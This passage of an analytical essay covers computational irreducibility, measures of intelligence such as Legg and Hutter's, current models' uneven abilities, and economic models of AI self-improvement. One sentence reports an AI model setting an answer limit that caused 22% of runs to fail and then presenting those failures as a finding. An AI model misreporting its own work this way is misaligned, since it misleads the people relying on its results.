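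The best evidence for a low threshold comes from *universal* systems, which can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting state. Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, is universal. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest* reports that Alex Smith proved that a tiny Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) is also universal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that three trivial rules can reproduce rule 110 if they alternate from cell to cell. These proofs show that very simple systems can be universal. It is still a conjecture that nearly all complicated-looking systems are universal, and no proof of universality is known even for rule 30.

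Irreducibility also does not follow from equal sophistication alone. Two computers that can solve the same problems may take very different amounts of time to solve them. A universal system may be running an easy computation. For example, we could set up rule 110 to run rule 90, and then use the shortcut for rule 90 to predict the result.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, prove part of what Wolfram needs. Some functions can be computed in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps. A universal machine can run the programs for these functions, so a method that made its every run much faster would compute them faster than is possible. There is therefore no general shortcut. A particular run may still have one, and Wolfram's question about rule 30 concerns a particular run. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*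 (2011) points out that the standard theory of computational complexity does not cover this case, since it classifies problems by how the work grows across many inputs.

Zwirn and Delahaye also found Wolfram's definition too strict. A program could technically avoid the original steps by going through slightly altered versions of the earlier states and correcting the last one, but nobody would call that a shortcut. On their definition, a function *f* is irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) must pass through results close to *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n* − 1). A result is close if getting from it to the true value takes no longer than about one *n*th of the whole computation. They prove that no program can compute such a function faster than the fastest program that lists all its values in order.

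However, Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, writes that no one has been able to prove that any function meets this definition, so rule 110 is only a candidate. Other researchers call rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, so whether there is a proven example depends on the definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also cites work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible depends on how it is represented. If so, a more intelligent mind might find a shortcut by representing the problem in a better way.

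### Predicting the large scale

People rarely need to know every detail of a system. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether a cellular automaton could be easier to predict if some of its detail was ignored. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N*, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked at the pattern only at every *N*th step. This *coarse-graining* succeeds if coarse-graining the starting pattern and then running a new rule on it always gives the same result as running the original rule and then coarse-graining.

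Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which every black region loses one cell at each end on every step. A solid run of 300 black cells that lines up with the blocks becomes 100 coarse cells, which vanish after 50 coarse steps. Each coarse step covers three steps of rule 146, so the run is gone after 150 steps. Anyone can work this out without running either rule, but the coarse description cannot predict the random-looking texture that replaces the run.

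Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether they had failed on the other 16, which include Rule 30, because of a lack of computing power or something deeper. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow later searched all blocks of up to seven cells for coarse-grainings between these 256 rules. The original method would have needed about 10²⁸ years for this search at a thousandth of a second per step. Song and Grochow found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 exceptions.

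Some of the successful predictions are trivial and useless. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if a coarse cell is black only when its block contains that sequence, every coarse cell turns white after one step and stays white. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld report a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours. Its coarse version has four colours, never changes, and shows where three kinds of lasting structure are.

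In the same paper, they argue that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. The rule for large blocks is an enormous table, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so the table must be very regular. They could not prove that this regularity makes coarse-graining possible, but in their experiments the success rate approached 100% as the tables became more regular. This held even when they allowed only coarse-grainings that divided the possible blocks evenly between black and white. If they are right, a process can be irreducible in detail and predictable on a large scale. This is useful only if the predictable features include the ones people care about.

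### Wolfram on bigger brains

A *pocket of reducibility* is Wolfram's term for a regularity that allows a shortcut inside an irreducible process. The shrinking regions of rule 146 and the repeating diagonals of rule 30 are examples. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains* (2025), he argues that minds work by exploiting such pockets. A brain cannot simulate the world in detail, so it reduces a huge amount of sensory input to a few features that matter and uses them to make a single stream of decisions.

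On this view, each concept corresponds to a pocket. The word "rock" lets us treat countless different images as the same thing and predict how that thing will behave. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while an artificial neural network can contain millions of internal patterns that work like concepts, most of them unnamed. Wolfram expects a bigger brain to hold more concepts. It could also keep more in mind at once than the five to seven items an adult can, and so follow more deeply nested sentences. To illustrate the present limit, he points out that people had long flown helicopters but could not fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying.

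A bigger brain should also reach deeper abstractions. Mathematicians went from numbers to variables, then to functions, and then to spaces of functions. Wolfram has watched users of his programming language learn its more abstract operations one level at a time, often over months or years. He thinks a bigger brain could learn further levels and notice analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn. There would always be more abstractions to reach, because no finite brain can explore all the pockets of computational reducibility.

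Wolfram then imagines a mind that carries out every possible computation. It would have no particular point of view and no single thread of experience, so it would no longer be a mind like ours. He concludes that a mind greater than ours would still have limits, and that removing all of them would leave only computation, like that in a storm.

The essay contains no measurements of how much ability each additional concept brings. Wolfram says that every irreducible system has infinitely many pockets, but some are useless, such as the prediction about rule 110. His picture also doesn't cover every possible superhuman system. OpenAI's 10,000 agents followed many lines of thought at once when they worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, and they could run programs for long calculations. A system that combines brain-like parts with ordinary computers can look for pockets and also simulate what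 lies outside them.

### What a superior mind could still do

If Wolfram is right, even a superintelligence would have to wait and see how some things turn out. Unlike chaos, where small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow, this limit applies even when the starting state is known exactly, as it is for the cellular automaton rule 30. Zwirn imagines beings who could simulate thousands of steps of an automaton almost instantly. Longer patterns would still surprise them, even though the ones that surprise us would not.

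Computational irreducibility could limit every mind and still leave large differences between them. Suppose that rule 30 has no shortcut. Computing *n* steps then takes work proportional to *n*², so someone with a million times as much computing power could look a thousand times as many steps ahead in the same time. The Principle of Computational Equivalence does not narrow this gap, since even a brain and a hurricane are computationally equivalent under it. As Chalmers replied to Bringsjord, systems in the same computational class can differ greatly in intelligence.

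There is also little reason to think that people have found most of the useful pockets of reducibility. Rule 30 had been studied for about forty years when *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* reported a new regularity in it in October 2026. A white triangle starts next to the disorderly right edge at every second row, and its width depends only on how many times the row number can be divided by 2.

A larger example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved it in November 2026. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean code and that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a human proof emerged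 while mathematicians were still checking the first one. The human proof is presumably far shorter, and if so, the length of the first proof was not evidence that no shortcut existed.

A decisive advantage requires only better foresight than one's rivals. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov without working out perfect play. A superior mind could also choose plans that depend as little as possible on irreducible processes. People already do this, and Wolfram notes that simple shapes and repetitive processes dominate the environment we build. Irreducibility seriously hinders a plan that needs an exact forecast of an economy decades ahead, but it matters much less if the planner can watch what happens and correct mistakes.

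### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further, arguing from the complexity of the world that human-level AI is impossible. Such a machine, they say, would have to reproduce what the human brain does. The brain is a complex system, whose parts and their interactions keep changing and whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, and they argue that mathematicians cannot model such systems accurately enough for a computer to reproduce their behaviour. Training on data does not help, in their view, because a complex system soon produces situations unlike those in the data. They consider conversation a clear example, since any remark can change the subject and what the speakers want from each other, and they predict that machines will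 never master it.

Wolfram's view implies nearly the opposite. An irreducible process is hard to predict, but a computer that has the rules can still run it. He inferred from his principle that ordinary computation must be enough for AI, because there is no higher level of computation. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could write down the rules of a brain. Zwirn gives them some support by pointing out that we know all the rules of a cellular automaton but almost nothing about the rules we would have to simulate to produce consciousness.

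Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest where it assumes that AI has to be based on a model of the brain. Developers built language models without one, by training networks on text, and GPT-4.5 passed for human in Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes is too short, and GPT-4 did fail when Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. But the prediction that machines will never master conversation is hard to defend when the remaining dispute is about how long they can pass for human.

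The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, because mathematics has fixed rules and a proof checker can catch every mistake. Their doubts are more plausible for open-ended work, where the situation keeps changing and results are harder to check. Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees on any of its own tasks fits this. But that finding covers only six models in 2026, and Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why no later system could do better.

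Even an AI based on the brain would only need to think roughly as well as a brain, not predict what a particular brain will do next. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that a model can sometimes leave out most of the detail and still get the large-scale behaviour exactly right. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain a model could leave out in this way.

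## Can intelligence be measured on one scale?

Chalmers's argument depends on comparing the intelligence of different minds, and each stage requires a more precise comparison. AI+ requires only ranking minds by intelligence, superintelligence requires comparing the distances between them, and the proportionality thesis requires expressing the differences as percentages. If minds differ in many unrelated ways, as Sloman and others suggest, there may be no correct way even to rank them.

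Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine does not require a single scale of intelligence, because such a machine surpasses people at everything. Suppose that a person scores 5 in mathematics and 5 in persuasion, machine A scores 9 and 2, and machine B scores 8 and 7. Machine B, like Good's machine, is superior to the person whatever weight we give each skill. Machine A is superior only if mathematics gets more than about 43% of the weight, so we need a scale to compare people with minds that are better at some skills and worse at others.

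### People, machines and the *g* factor

The best evidence for a single scale comes from human test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests, with *g* usually accounting for 40 to 50% of the differences in scores. This pattern doesn't show that the correlations have a single cause in the brain, because Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that separate abilities would also correlate if each helped the others to develop.

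We can learn little about machines from the *g* factor, because it describes differences among people, who all have the same kind of brain. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Language models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, but this may be because newer models have usually had more training of every kind. The best models still rank differently in different subjects. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, with separate versions for particular fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

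IQ scores cannot be extended to superintelligence. They show where someone stands among other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of someone who scores 100. On a normal distribution, about one person in 77 billion would score that high, and about eight billion people are alive.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, assumes in The Technium's *A Taxonomy of Minds* that a mind that is better in some dimensions will be worse in others. His list of possible minds includes a very fast human mind, a general intelligence without self-awareness, and a slow mind spread over a great distance. But such trade-offs apply only while resources and designs stay fixed. A car built for speed burns more fuel, yet a modern car can be both faster and more fuel-efficient than one from 1950. Similarly, a mind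 with more computing power or a better design could surpass people in every dimension. Kelly also lists minds that can create a "greater" mind, which requires some way of ranking minds.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they proposed a formal one, based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

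Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

An invented example with only three environments shows how the formula works.

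| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent P's reward | Agent Q's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent P scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006 = 0.256, and agent Q scores 0.125 + 0.100 + 0.056 = 0.281, so Q is more intelligent.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose that on another machine, environments 2 and 3 each take one more bit. Their weights fall to 1/16 and 1/32, P scores 0.241 and Q scores 0.203, so P now ranks as more intelligent. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. But if the translator is 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of 10³⁰. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any computable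 agent can score as close to the maximum as you like on some reference machine.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. A longer calculation gets closer to the true value, but nobody can tell how close. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

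Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Oddly, if the shortest program for a game of chess against some opponent were 1,000 bits long, perfect play in that game would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score under these weights. Preferring simple hypotheses may help an agent learn, but that does not make simple problems more important.

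Every agent's score lies between 0 and 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the score therefore cannot explode. But he adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might determine which survive. He doubts that people are already near the maximum, though he cannot rule it out.

Universal intelligence puts all agents on one scale, but only because someone has chosen how much weight each environment gets. When one agent does better than another in some environments and worse in others, that choice can decide which counts as more intelligent.

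### Skill or the ability to learn?

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce almost any skill in a system by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. If two programs start with the same knowledge and come to play chess equally well, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet, questions whether this covers everything people mean by intelligence but accepts it as one manifestation.

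Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that made no reference to humans. Chollet holds that a measure always applies to some range of tasks, and that we should compare general AI with people, using systems that start with built-in knowledge similar to ours. His ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

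Recent results make that warning more plausible. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Yet in July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. The two tests may have covered different models, so the results do not directly conflict. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows efficient learning only if the model had little practice on similar puzzles during training.

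Efficiency doesn't give a single ranking either, because learning uses several resources. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, but takes years, whereas developers can train a model in months. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on whether we count words or time.

### Putting numbers on an order

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a less familiar problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what numbers to give them. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose that a program gains 50 points a year and keeps playing an opponent who never improves. Ignoring draws, we get these results:

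| Year | Program's Elo rating | Odds of beating the opponent | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

When a player's Elo rating grows linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially and the chance of winning levels off, although all three describe the same games. Thorstad cites chess as a field where exponentially more computing power brought only linear progress. That progress was also exponential when measured by odds. This weakens his evidence from chess and Go, but it does not directly affect his evidence from weather prediction or protein folding, where researchers do not use Elo ratings.

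A measure can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that fails at one task in 100 averages 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in 1,000 averages 1,000. If the second system stops failing, this average becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

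Hutter gives a similar example, in which a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily to 1, the value for perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same program becomes infinitely intelligent when it reaches perfect play. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a perfect player seems a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001 on that scale, not infinitely more.

Ord applies the point to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. An infinite horizon would mean only that the model could do the benchmark's kinds of computer task perfectly and for any length of time. The model might still lack creativity or be unable to go on learning.

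Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. A quantity grows without limit only if its logarithm does too, and if one reaches infinity at a certain date, so does the other. Choosing between a scale and its logarithm therefore affects whether growth looks exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity, which in Ord's analysis also requires the generation time to approach zero. Chalmers's argument depends more on the scale because it relies on percentage gains. His restatement, which replaces intelligence with a capacity *G*, still needs a scale on which *G* can rise by 10%.

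### Who would notice an explosion?

Hutter also considers what an intelligence explosion would look like, imagining a society of uploaded people in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers. If the people and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that the world outside seems to slow down. If the speed grows hyperbolically, they live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time. The extra computing power could instead run more inhabitants, but then no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, though Hutter sees no clear sign that such gains continue as groups grow.

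Outsiders could at first record events in the simulation and study them in slow motion. Later their equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only broad physical properties. The computers would have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. If the computers also took over more and more matter, outsiders would have to compete for resources or flee. Outsiders might not observe an intelligence explosion in any of these cases, and Hutter wonders whether one would then have happened at all. But they could still judge the inhabitants by any results sent out, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

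Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve until it has made full use of its information. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

Toby Walsh's answer to Vinge's question about the fast-thinking dog, as summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is that no increase in speed would let a dog beat a decent human at chess. That is convincing for dogs, but a chess program that searches through possible moves plays better when it has more time. Hutter accordingly says that extra computing power helps only if the decision-making algorithm uses it well. Chalmers's stipulation that speed does not count as intelligence therefore suits a dog's brain better than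 a search program, because a faster copy of the program would win more games under the same time limit.

### The uneven abilities of current systems

The AI systems of late 2026 resemble machine A in the earlier example. They have solved mathematical problems that no one else had solved. Besides the proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's AI proved a result on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the theory behind the strong nuclear force. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version and that the written proof is 1,147 pages long.

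The same systems do worse at ordinary office work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

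*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models' work fared when Epoch graded it by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. This does not mean they were 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because they may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 could usually do a simple chart-making task acceptably, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates the work.

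*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), which Epoch published in November, reports results for newer models, with average scores of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. None of them met the standard for employees on any task, so the same work that earned Fable 5.2 an average of 82% had a success rate of zero. An employer who wants drafts to correct would care about the average, while one who wants to leave the work entirely to AI would care about the success rate.

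The ranking of two models can also depend on which tasks are selected. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Fable was 17 points ahead on Epoch's own work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but did badly at software engineering. GDPx is a set of 206 tasks from fields where its makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. These rankings can all be right, because each weights tasks differently.

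In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick answers that it almost is, but that its gaps are hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Mollick's standard allows weaknesses that would disqualify a system under Good's definition.

The ability that matters for an intelligence explosion is AI research, which is also a mixture of skills. In Epoch's October test, the leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Building better AI requires all of these skills. How much of Chalmers's *G* such a system has therefore depends on whether people still choose its experiments and check its conclusions.

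## Would self-improvement speed up or slow down?

If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement would add to the research effort, but the next one might take more effort to find. Thorstad expects the growing difficulty to outweigh the added effort. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is the main philosophical treatment of the question. He calls the key quantity the return on *cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

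Yudkowsky draws some of his evidence from human evolution. Natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for millions of years, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so he inferred that extra brainpower had not brought sharply diminishing returns. This is evidence about only half of the feedback loop, because smarter apes did not make natural selection better at designing brains. Yudkowsky also wanted each side to state its assumptions about returns as curves that historical evidence could refute, and economists have since supplied some.

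### A model of the feedback loop

Most recent work adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord gives its central equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI (how much work a given amount of computing power can do), *L* is research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

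The exponent *λ* measures returns to effort. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way. The exponent *β* measures the fishing-out effect, or how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth in efficiency slows whenever *β* is above zero. If *β* is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

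Now suppose that AI does all the research. Twice as much efficiency means that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*, where *C* is computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If *C* stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). When *λ* is larger than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. When *λ* is smaller, each doubling takes longer. The table shows how many months each doubling takes in three cases, if the first takes a year.

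| Doubling | *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Tenth | 0.5 | 12 | 272 |
| First ten together | 40 | 120 | 898 |

Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient, take just over three years in the first case and 75 years in the last. In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months.

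Ord uses *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β*, whereas most other writers use it for the ratio *λ*/*β*. Both are above 1 exactly when *λ* is larger than *β*, but their values differ. In the first case of the table, Ord's *r* is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. From here on, "returns" means the ratio.

Progress could begin with a large burst even if returns are below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If automation multiplied research labour by 10,000, with *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 1, progress would at first be 100 times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling every year, it would rise 10,000-fold in just under three years before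 progress slowed to its old pace. This assumes that the new researchers have all the computing power they need for experiments, which is doubtful.

The model avoids the problem of measuring intelligence only because its AI researchers, like Solomonoff's, increase in number but not in intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

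### Estimates of the returns

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, which equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law imply returns of about 5 for computer chips. This is probably too high here, because Bloom and colleagues measured research spending, which pays for equipment as well as labour, while the model adds only labour.

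*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects estimates for software from several teams. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied image recognition and language models. Tom Davidson worked on one estimate with Daniel Eth and another with Thomas Houlden, both in 2025.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
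|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimate for language models, the most relevant field, is the most favourable to an explosion.

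In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also used figures from Erdil and colleagues. A reader who checked the first draft against that source found mistakes, and Kirk-Giannini acknowledged two. The draft gave the lower end of a range as 0.082 instead of 0.82. It also gave a central value of 1.58, from a complicated statistical model, when they had meant to use the simpler estimate of 1.66. The corrections do not change the conclusion much, since the central value stays above 1 and the range still starts below 1.

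Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how much progress would speed up if AI did all the research. Averaged over three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This calculation needs some caution because a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ord's version of the model rules out. If we lower *λ* to 1 and keep the returns the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The original equation also reaches infinity less than two months after the tenfold point, so it must fail by then.

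The estimates have several weaknesses, some of which could make them too high and others too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the period studied, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true returns lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the true returns higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors, which can mislead in either direction. Economists also tested the model on inputs that grew by a few percent a year, not on a workforce that might multiply within months. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence for hyperbolic growth inconclusive, but recommends preparing for it.

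Tadepalli objects to the model itself because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Progress then keeps accelerating only if AI both becomes cheaper quickly enough at the tasks it can do and takes over new tasks quickly enough. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if it only takes over new tasks, a fixed stock of computers has to be spread over more and more of them.

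Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's test, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates returns of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws.

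Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. In his model, the speed of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs together. The fifth of the draws with the slowest progress never produced an explosion, while the fifth with the fastest produced one 85% of the time. AI companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably by publishing how quickly their efficiency improves.

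### Does research need more computing power?

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. The slowdown from a shortage of computing power for experiments depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which measures how easily extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If *σ* is 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. If *σ* is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

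Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so if labour and computing power can easily replace each other, the companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher.

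They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted raw computing power, *σ* was 2.58, so labour could easily replace it. In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Such experiments needed more computing power as the models grew, and *σ* was −0.10. *σ* cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

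The condition for an explosion driven by software alone depends on whether *σ* is above or below 1. If it is above 1, *λ* must exceed *β*, as in the familiar condition. If it is below 1, *β* must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as the computing power used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong proportion would matter little if the true one stayed constant, but could distort the results if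 it changed over time. The second version is especially sensitive to this error, because a constant proportion there implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

Researchers might avoid the bottleneck by experimenting on small models and extrapolating. If they can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But this is a one-time gain, and the bottleneck returns once they have used it up. To avoid it permanently, they would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient software does not help by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

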